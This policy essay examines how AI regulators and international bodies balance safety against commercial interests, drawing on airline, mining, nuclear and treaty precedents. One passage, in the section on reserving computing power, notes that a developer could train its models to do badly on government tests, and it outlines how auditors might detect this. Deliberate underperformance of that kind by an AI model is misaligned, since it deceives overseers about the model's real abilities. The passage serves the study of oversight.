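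Peter Madsen, a management professor, found a similar pattern in 915 accidents at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were very close to its goal, which Madsen based on the airline's recent performance. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below the goal. He doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit, but thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach.

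Madsen's pattern may help explain why earlier airline studies disagreed. If he is right, rising profits make an airline more dangerous as it approaches its profit target and safer once it has passed that target. A study that fits a straight line to profit and safety data could find either effect, or none.

Booms can also make workplaces less safe. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used swings in world metal prices to study American mines. Higher prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules, but injuries fell when a change only gave mines more cash. A high metal price makes every hour of production more valuable, so stopping work to fix a hazard costs more, whereas extra cash alone doesn't change that cost.

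Frontier AI developers currently resemble a mine in a boom more than a failing airline. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. The company can afford safety work, and it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, in its draft prospectus the company describes frequent releases as necessary to stay competitive, and says safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

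OpenAI's behavior fits the idea that whether a firm meets its targets matters more for safety than whether it is short of cash. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests in late September 2026, when its sales were surging. In December, it missed its revenue targets and told staff to favor projects that pay off quickly. It had ample cash both times. However, the two decisions were about different things, so they are weak evidence.

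The older studies should also be applied to AI with some care, because the victims may be different. Injured workers cost their employer money through lost production and higher wages, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation higher injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. A company with spare cash therefore has a financial reason to spend some of it on safety. An AI developer has less reason to do so when the victims would be strangers, and it may spend the extra cash on training a more capable model instead. The warning about targets probably applies to AI better than the reassurance about cash.

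### Reserving computing power

A regulator could let developers keep earning money while limiting how fast they build more dangerous models. AI Futures Project proposes doing this by controlling how developers divide their computing power. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to run its models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

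Checking the customer share is fairly simple. Auditors with the same access as trusted employees would confirm that the company was serving outsiders. The obvious way to cheat is to have a friendly firm use the model to produce training data, count this as customer service, and then buy the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

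The safety share is harder to check, because the same experiment often makes a model both safer and more capable, and the company understands its experiments better than any auditor. AI Futures Project would require the company to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then bear the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design.

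Publication may lead a company to protect its best code by keeping it out of these experiments, which would make the research less informative about the models it sells. The group suggests starting at 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it advanced capabilities, and raising this to a figure such as 25% once the arrangement produces useful safety work.

The government would also test companies' unreleased models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. A company could train its models to do badly on those tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by searching the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

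On Gan's figures, paying customers account for well under half of Anthropic's spending on computing, so the rule would roughly double that share or more. Anthropic says demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply, which suggests it could sell much of the extra capacity. But it also warns that some of its infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs. If chips meant for training couldn't serve customers well, the rule would leave the company paying for machines it couldn't use.

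The rule would slow research by a smaller proportion than it cuts computing power, because research speed depends on the square root of the computing power used. Gan's model starts with half of all computing power going to capability research, and the most dangerous period of development then lasts 18 months. AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, so the effective share would be 10%. Under Gan's formula, this fivefold cut lengthens the period by about ten months, to about 28 months.

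One reason is that the total keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so 5% of the total after 20 months is as much as 50% of the starting total. A company could therefore largely escape the limit by buying more chips. A regulator could prevent this by lowering the research share as the total grows.

AI Futures Project also argues that fixed shares slow progress most while models are still relatively weak, even though extra time would be worth more later. It suggests instead letting companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. This would not restrict sales, and the public could use a new model before it could speed up its maker's research. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as research.

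### Regulating developers and the firms that adapt their models

Safety rules don't always cost companies money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, the adapter decides how much to add, and they share the revenue. Each firm's costs rise with the square of its own contribution.

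The table applies their formulas to the simplest case, with revenue split equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Rule | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, adapter 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each firm contributes 0.25. A weak rule that applies only to the adapter makes the product less safe. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.38 in any case, so it contributes nothing and still collects half the revenue. The adapter makes the whole contribution and earns much less, but still enough to stay in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule will backfire like this whenever the two firms share revenue. A law that regulated hospitals' and banks' use of AI but not its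 developers would run this risk.

Stricter rules on both firms double the safety of the product and raise both profits by a third. The firms don't choose this outcome on their own because each pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. They could promise each other to do more, but the adapter acts last and would gain by breaking its promise. The law makes that promise believable by requiring the extra work.

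Both results depend on customers paying more for a safer product. Otherwise, neither firm would invest in safety voluntarily, so a weak rule would have nothing to undermine and a strict one would only cost the firms money. The assumption is reasonable for a bank that wants a reliable AI model, but much less so for safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen, since most customers gain little from them and the victims aren't party to the sale. The economic model also leaves out competing developers and assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly. It supports regulating both firms where customers value safety, but for catastrophic harms a legislature should expect its rules to reduce profits.

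### Which commercial interests deserve weight

A developer's ability to keep paying for its safeguards is the commercial interest with a real safety argument behind it. Anthropic can cover its computing contracts for now, but if its sales collapsed for a few years, it might default. Its lenders could then press for cuts to whatever didn't earn money, including the staff who watch for misuse and protect the models from theft.

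Even when a developer's financial trouble threatens its safety work, releasing a dangerous model would be a poor remedy. A regulator could instead require each developer to set aside enough money to run its monitoring and security for, say, two years, and a legislature could protect that money from creditors. The reserve would pay for the safeguards even if the company failed. A small developer might struggle to fund it, so the amount should depend on how dangerous the developer's models are.

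No comparable argument supports protecting growth, a share price or an earnings forecast. The studies of targets suggest that regulators should supervise firms more closely when these are at stake. Madsen recommends that aviation regulators concentrate on airlines close to their financial goals. An AI regulator could ask developers for their internal sales targets in confidence and test a product more thoroughly when its launch would decide whether the company met them.

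Developers sometimes defend their market position on safety grounds, arguing that if a careful company falls behind, a careless one will lead. This could be true of a particular company, but every company can say it, and a regulator can't easily tell which of them is right. The argument is also much weaker once the same requirements bind all competitors, because meeting them no longer puts the careful company behind. It remains a serious argument where some competitors are in countries the regulator can't reach.

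## Separating the regulator from the promoter

Any rule for ranking safety against commercial interests depends on the officials who apply it. An official who must help an industry grow as well as keep it safe has a reason to accept weak evidence of safety, because every refusal makes it harder to promote growth. A body with a legal duty to do both has a dual mandate. A legislature can accept this arrangement, give the safety work to a separate agency under the same minister, or give it to an agency that no minister controls. Governments have usually chosen separation after a disaster, believing that officials who don't have to promote an industry will be stricter.

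### Four separations

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed nuclear power and licensed reactors. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a study of regulators with several jobs, recounts years of complaints that the AEC's safety programs were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from a meltdown. Gilinsky (2024), a former nuclear regulator, writes that the AEC kept its safety staff "on a short leash", mainly to stop them from obstructing a demonstration reactor that its commissioners hoped would lead to hundreds of commercial orders, which never came. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take over licensing, and gave development to a forerunner of the Department of Energy.

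The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner carrying oxygen generators in its hold caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of being too lenient with a young, fast-growing airline. That autumn Congress removed promotion from the FAA's list of purposes and made safety its highest priority. This was the mildest of the four reforms, because it changed only the wording of the law. The same officials stayed in the same agency, and another section of the law still requires its head to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

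The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, sold offshore drilling leases, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety on the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and spilling several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide these jobs among three agencies. All three stayed in his department, so the Secretary still oversaw both lease sales and safety regulation.

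Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After an earthquake and tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the government took the regulator out of the ministry and merged it with an advisory safety commission. The resulting Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in 2012 and is attached to the Environment Ministry.

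The later record is mixed. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened five years after Congress broke up the AEC. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. By contrast, in 2024 Japan's new regulator rejected an owner's request to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. But Japan had also adopted stricter safety standards after Fukushima, so moving the regulator out of the ministry doesn't fully explain the decision.

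### Do agencies with several jobs perform worse?

Carrigan tested whether agencies do worse when they combine regulation with other work. He used grades that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. He calculated a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies, using the part of each grade that measured whether a program had achieved its goals and giving more weight to better-funded programs. He classed an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one other kind, such as grants or research. He also used a government survey that asked employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

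| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the other agencies as a group, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The gap was just as wide after Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning.

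Carrigan found no sign that agencies with dual mandates sacrifice their regulatory work to their other job, as critics usually predict. Mixed agencies averaged 49 for their regulatory programs and 48 for the rest, so they did both jobs about equally badly. Some agencies could have neglected safety and others promotion, with the differences canceling out in the averages. Still, the results suggest that taking away a regulator's promotional work may help mainly by giving its staff a clearer job.

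In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programs performed worse largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Employees in that position were less certain about their agency's priorities. By this reasoning, an AI regulator could probably fund university research without much harm, but it shouldn't help a company it regulates, such as OpenAI, win government contracts.

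### Why the offshore drilling case is disputed

Salazar blamed the structure of MMS for its weak supervision of drilling, but Carrigan thinks politics explains much of it. According to a Cato Institute review of his later book, the agency was itself the product of an earlier separation. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had struggled to collect royalties alongside its scientific work, and politicians and government auditors approved. Congress almost abolished MMS in the 1990s, then passed a law in 1995 to encourage deepwater drilling. MMS could secure its future by leasing more of the seabed and bringing in more money. Before the explosion, President Obama and members of Congress generally praised the agency.

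If elected politicians wanted more drilling, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure from them. MMS also kept its revenue staff largely in Colorado and its Gulf drilling staff in Louisiana, so the wish to collect royalties is less likely to have weakened inspections. This defense of the combined agency is much less convincing for leasing, because the same division regulated drilling and ran the lease sales.

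In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) argues that combining missions is sometimes better than separating them, mainly because it helps with coordination. Two jobs with conflicting goals can still depend on the same information, and officials who work apart may not share it.

The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates and also supervises banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said its attention to interest rates had distracted it from failing banks. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that the Fed's expertise made it well suited to supervising large banks, and supporters of the arrangement added that supervision gave it data it needed to set rates. Congress left supervision with the Fed but created a vice chairman position to oversee it. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which the Fed houses but doesn't direct.

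Carrigan warns that keeping regulation and promotion in separate departments of one agency can produce the same failures of coordination, and that telling staff to put one job first can lead them to neglect the other. A safety regulator's neglect of promotion may be acceptable to a legislature that cares most about preventing catastrophe, especially if another agency can do the promoting.

His numbers aren't enough to decide how an AI regulator should be organized. President George W. Bush's officials gave the grades, and agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher, though the study adjusted for this. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The grades also measured progress towards goals that each agency had helped to set, so a regulator with modest goals could score well while its industry remained dangerous. The study compared different agencies over the same few years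 instead of following any of them before and after a split, so mixed agencies may have scored lower because governments give extra jobs to agencies whose work is already harder. The results are decent evidence that mixed agencies are worse run, but they don't establish that mixed agencies allow more accidents.

### Moving a separated regulator back

A government can also weaken a separation without merging agencies. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and would not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Congress also required the new statement to be consistent with the 1974 law that split the AEC.

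The NRC's lawyers read this narrowly. In *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024) concluded that the NRC was still an independent regulator with no promotional role. They pointed out that Congress had dropped words from an early draft that would have added improving "the general welfare" to the NRC's mission. They knew of no other country's nuclear regulator whose mission statement mentioned efficiency.

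The commissioners went further than their lawyers had suggested. The NRC's old mission statement began by saying that the agency "licenses and regulates" the civilian use of radioactive materials. The new one, reproduced in the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), says that the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Caputo defended this approach in *Commissioner Caputo's Comments on SECY-24-0083*. She wrote that the NRC should enable nuclear energy "rather than encumbering it", that its strategic plans had used the word "enable" twenty years earlier, and that safety still came first.

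President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), in May 2025. Under the order, the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". When it licenses reactors, it must consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security as well as safety. The order also required the NRC to cut staff, set fixed deadlines for its decisions and finish rewriting its regulations by late November 2026.

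The NRC has since issued a series of rules:

- In March 2026 it approved a new licensing route for advanced reactors. The draft would have required plants to keep the public's radiation doses from their releases as low as reasonably achievable, but the final rule doesn't. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, reports the NRC's explanation that its general radiation rules were sufficient.
- In October it allowed applicants to reuse test data from military and Department of Energy demonstration reactors. The NRC says it will still review each design independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
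- In November it set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a license. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that it dropped a plan to restrict the use of representatives who aren't lawyers.
- Also in November, it narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress established in 1957. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections by December 17.

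In July the NRC had also proposed a 553-page rewrite of its main reactor regulations, according to POWER's *Executive Order 14300*.

The change to the advisory committee deserves the most attention from anyone designing an AI regulator. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC will no longer have to send license renewal applications to the committee. The committee will also lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research, and its right to propose a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The NRC expects to save less than $400,000 a year, which is too little to explain the change. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the committee can now concentrate on new safety issues and help the NRC reach decisions on time. That may be true, but the NRC will also receive less unsolicited criticism.

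### The arguments over the nuclear reforms

Supporters of the reforms say that the NRC protected people from tiny risks and ignored the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. According to the order, only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and the fuels people burn instead also damage health. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest operator of American nuclear plants, complained at the signing that the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones". Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* argues that the NRC has had the authority since its creation to consider nuclear power's benefits and has failed to use it.

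The point about other fuels is serious because it concerns harm to the public rather than the industry's revenue. If a regulator delays a safe reactor and people burn coal instead, some people will die from the pollution. The number of reactors is weaker evidence, because new plants have been very expensive to build and natural gas has been cheap, so utilities would probably have ordered few reactors even if the regulator had been faster.

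Opponents expect the pressure to reach the engineers who review designs. Gilinsky thinks Congress wants reviewers to feel that every hour they take deprives society of an hour of nuclear energy. He also objects that the ADVANCE Act refers to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", where the older law required "adequate protection". The NRC says the extra words only explain the standard, but he thinks they weaken it. In *"ADVANCE Act" Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2024) accuses Congress of erasing 50 years of independent oversight by asking the NRC to protect investors as well as the public.

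Lyman overstates what happened to the law. The Atomic Energy Act still requires adequate protection regardless of cost, and the order cannot override statutes. If the economy's need for power led the NRC to license a reactor that lacked adequate protection, opponents would have a strong case in court.

But courts rarely examine the hundreds of technical judgments that determine whether a reactor meets the minimum, and those judgments depend on who makes them and how much time they have. The NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A reviewer with less experience and a fixed deadline is more likely to accept an applicant's analysis, even if she cares just as much about safety as her predecessor did. The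 rules are too new for anyone to know whether reactors will be less safe.

### Where the AI assessors sit

Three public bodies do most of the official assessment of frontier AI models in the United States, Britain and the European Union. All of them work close to officials who promote AI, but only the European one has legal power over developers.

| Body | Where it sits | Promotional aims | Power over a release |
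|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | Its own work includes encouraging adoption and American dominance | None of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Its ministry seeks AI investment and growth | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | The office itself supports AI innovation | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on the Commission's behalf |

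CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. CAISI tests models before release under agreements with their developers, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. It also openly promotes AI. In February it launched a program to get AI agents widely adopted while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. In August NIST joined a national program to accelerate AI innovation, but assigned that work to other centers (NIST, 2026).

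CAISI therefore supports the companies whose models it tests. Carrigan's research would suggest a problem if CAISI also had to restrain those companies, but it has no power to do so. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have done its own testing only days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence, and the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's advisers. A department that promotes business can evidently be severe with a particular company, but it may be severe or lenient for reasons unrelated to the tests.

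Political control has also disrupted CAISI's work. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the acting director, Arvind Raman, also leads the Commerce office that oversees CAISI. Legal independence would have protected Anthropic as well as the public, so companies have a reason to support it.

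Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but its ministry also courts AI companies. On the same day in February 2025, ministers gave the institute its present name and announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute can't order developers to do anything and needs their consent to test unreleased models.

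Yet the British institute appears to have done better than CAISI. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found but none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair, since CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings and its findings may never appear in public. But it suggests that money and skilled staff can matter more to the quality of an assessment than which ministry the assessor belongs to.

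The EU AI Office is the closest of the three to the old AEC. The Commission set it up in 2024 with units for safety and for enforcing the law alongside others for innovation and robotics. Since August 2026 the Commission, relying on the AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. The conflict between regulating and promoting is probably mild when the developer is American, because the EU has little wish to promote OpenAI. It would be much sharper if the office had to restrict a model from Mistral, the French company that many European politicians hope will compete with American developers.

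### Designing a separate AI regulator

A body with no promotional duties should decide whether to permit a release, but not every AI expert in government needs to work there. Testers need early access to models and frequent contact with the engineers who built them, and a body like CAISI may get both more easily because companies see it as helpful. It could continue testing, as long as the law required it to send its results to the regulator and allowed it to publish them without a minister's approval. The regulator would then have to explain publicly why it had followed or rejected them.

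In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the center harder to abolish, but permanent legal status alone would not oblige anyone to act on its findings.

Legislatures can also protect a regulator's leaders by giving them fixed terms and allowing their removal only for good cause. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, caution that formal independence doesn't guarantee independence in practice, and the NRC's recent history supports them. They report that many experts consider a regulator's own source of income the most important protection, because politicians who control an agency's budget can control the agency. Others fear that a regulator funded by industry fees will start to serve the industry,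 though Carrigan and Poole found little evidence either way.

The kind of fee also affects a regulator's incentives. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which allowed the president to accuse it of prolonging reviews to earn more. His order uses the same fees to enforce the new deadlines, by capping how much the NRC can recover for each review. An AI regulator would be less exposed to both problems if every frontier developer paid a fixed annual levy, because its income would not depend on how long it spent reviewing a model.

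## How international bodies rank safety and commerce

International bodies set standards for governments to apply and rarely have power over companies. Many of those governments have an industry of their own to defend. Courts seldom review the results, so a mandate's general aims matter less than its rules on what a government has to prove, how many votes it needs, and what happens if the members can't agree.

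### Atomic energy

Article II of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The IAEA must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. It can suspend help to a country that breaks this condition, so the condition takes priority over promoting nuclear power. But the condition concerns only military use, so a civilian reactor can meet it and still be dangerous.

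Article III deals with accidents by letting the Agency write safety standards, which bind its own operations and the projects it assists. Elsewhere, the standards apply only if a country asks for them. A government that finds a standard too expensive for its power companies can leave it out of national law.

Article 8(2) of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member to keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The IAEA, the convention's secretariat, combines promotion and safety itself, but this is less inconsistent than it seems because the Agency doesn't license reactors.

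After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required countries to design reactors to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination beyond the site. Countries would also have had to apply these objectives to plants already running, which would have been the expensive part. The United States and Russia, which both have many old reactors, opposed the amendment. American officials argued, reasonably, that ratification would take years and leave members under different rules. In February 2015 the members dropped the amendment and issued the Vienna Declaration, which has no legal force. It asks owners of existing plants for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

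That wording is close to the British test for mines and factories, but no court enforces it. Under the convention, governments review one another's reports at a meeting every three years, and a country that has done too little faces criticism from its peers but no penalty.

### Civil aviation

The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Article 44 lists nine aims without ranking them. They include "safe and orderly growth", economical air transport, the safety of flight, and the prevention of waste from unreasonable competition.

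Even so, ICAO has put safety first when the danger was clear. In February 2016 its governing council barred airlines from carrying lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger planes, where a fire could kill hundreds of people. American tests had shown that burning batteries could overwhelm the fire suppression in a plane's hold. The council still let cargo planes, which carry a small crew, transport the batteries at no more than 30% charge, and it let passengers bring their laptops.

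Battery makers opposed the ban, but pilots and aircraft manufacturers had asked for it. A crash frightens customers away from every airline, so strict rules are profitable for much of the aviation industry. Frontier AI developers have a weaker version of this incentive, since a disaster caused by one company's model could turn the public against all of them. Banks and hospitals would make better allies for an AI regulator, because they would suffer from AI-assisted cyberattacks and don't depend on selling models for revenue.

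Article 38 also lets a country depart from an ICAO standard that it finds impracticable to follow, provided it notifies the organization of the difference. Other countries can then refuse to recognize its certificates, which would deny its airlines access to foreign airports. Much of the enforcement depends on this threat. It has no obvious equivalent for AI models, which people in one country can use while the models run in another.

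### Protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, ranks the two aims much more clearly. Its members agree to ban a substance by a certain date and then consider exceptions. In 1992 they decided that a use counts as essential only if it is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society" and has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, members allow new production only if existing stocks can't meet the need and users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce emissions.

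A manufacturer's lost sales are irrelevant to the first condition. Cost matters to the second, because an alternative that users can't afford is not economically feasible. Developed countries stopped most production of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, at the start of 1996, but members kept allowing some production for asthma inhalers. Patients needed the inhalers, and drug companies took years to develop versions with other propellants. As the new versions reached pharmacies, the exemptions shrank and then ended.

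In 1997 the members adopted a less strict test for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilize soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. A country could claim a "critical use" if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and growers had no feasible alternative. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 use.

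The wording explains only part of the difference. American growers also had political influence, and their fields differed in soil and climate, so a substitute that worked on one farm could fail on another. But the 1997 test, unlike the 1992 test, let them argue from the harm to their market. A treaty that banned dangerous AI models and allowed exceptions for medical research should copy the 1992 wording. It should also copy the condition about stocks, so that an exception depends on whether researchers could do the same work with an existing model.

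### Mining the seabed

The International Seabed Authority controls mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. Article 145 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires it to ensure effective protection of the marine environment from the harmful effects of mining. A 1994 agreement adds that development must follow "sound commercial principles", but the phrase comes from a section that mainly restricts subsidies, so a mining company would have trouble using it to excuse pollution.

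The voting rules favor mining much more strongly. An expert commission reviews each application. If it recommends approval, the Authority's 36-member council can reject the application only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the council's chambers. One chamber consists of four countries that have invested heavily in seabed mining, so two of them could block a rejection that the other 34 members wanted. If the council doesn't decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the application is approved automatically.

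Under the 1994 agreement, a country that plans to apply for a mining permit can also demand that the council finish its mining regulations within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application. Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made that demand in June 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. The council declared that nobody should begin commercial mining until it had adopted the regulations, and dozens of governments have since called for a pause or a moratorium.

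At the start of 2026, the Authority had no regulations for commercial mining and had approved no commercial mine. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company applied for an American permit within days. In January 2026 the responsible American agency changed its rules so that a company could apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time.

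Governments that wanted a pause got one within the Authority, even though its voting rules favored miners, but the pause did not bind the one large country outside it. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if either the United States or China stayed out.

### Keeping the industry out

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention has the rule most hostile to commercial interests. Article 5.3 requires members to protect their tobacco control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Guidelines from 2008 call the conflict between the industry and public health irreconcilable. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies openly and only when strictly necessary, and to refuse partnerships with them.

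Members have applied this even to a police organization. Interpol wanted observer status at their meetings, where it could have helped with their work on cigarette smuggling. In 2012 it accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International for work against illegal trade, and the members declined to admit it, giving up some expertise to keep out an organization with industry funding.

The rule governs who may influence a policy but doesn't set how much weight each side of the decision should get. A health ministry can follow it fully and still choose a low cigarette tax because the finance ministry fears losing revenue.

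The tobacco-control model would transfer badly to AI. Cigarettes kill when people use them as intended, so public health officials have little to gain from helping the industry. Most uses of AI models are harmless or beneficial, and regulators need developers to explain how the models work and give testers access. A narrower version makes sense, however. Developers could be required to provide evidence but have no seat on the body that judges it, and that body could refuse their money.

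### An atomic agency for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a new International AI Agency with the IAEA's combination of duties. It would write safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and governments followed them, and promote research and access. Its mandate would be to increase AI's contribution to peace, health and prosperity while ensuring, "so far as it is able", that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way.

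Belfield changes the IAEA original more than the borrowed phrases suggest. The IAEA must prevent military use of its help, while his agency would have to prevent unsafe development and deployment altogether. His agency would promote computing power for poorer countries, training and AI projects for the public good, which are benefits to users rather than profits for developers. But a country that gains access to AI usually becomes a developer's customer, so the agency's promotional staff and the developers would often want the same thing.

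If promotion and safety conflict, the wording leans towards safety, since "ensuring" is a stronger verb than "accelerate". National regulators would settle most such conflicts, because they would decide whether to permit a training run or a release. The agency would check their work, and a proposed Secure Chips Agreement would penalise countries without a certified system of regulation by barring them from importing advanced AI chips.

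Belfield replies to three criticisms. Some critics say governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. He replies that testing models will produce evidence they can agree on. Others say software is too intangible to inspect. He accepts this for the finished model, but says inspectors could monitor training because it needs huge data centers and specialized chips from very few suppliers. Others call the IAEA a failure. He replies that most assessments find it successful, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it.

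The second reply is persuasive only while frontier training requires enormous facilities. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training across many sites removed that need.

The main objection, to my mind a harder one than any of the three, concerns the penalty.

Denying a country chips means American firms lose sales there. The agency's strongest sanction would therefore depend on whether chip-exporting governments were willing to put safety ahead of their own companies' revenue.

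### Halting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades.

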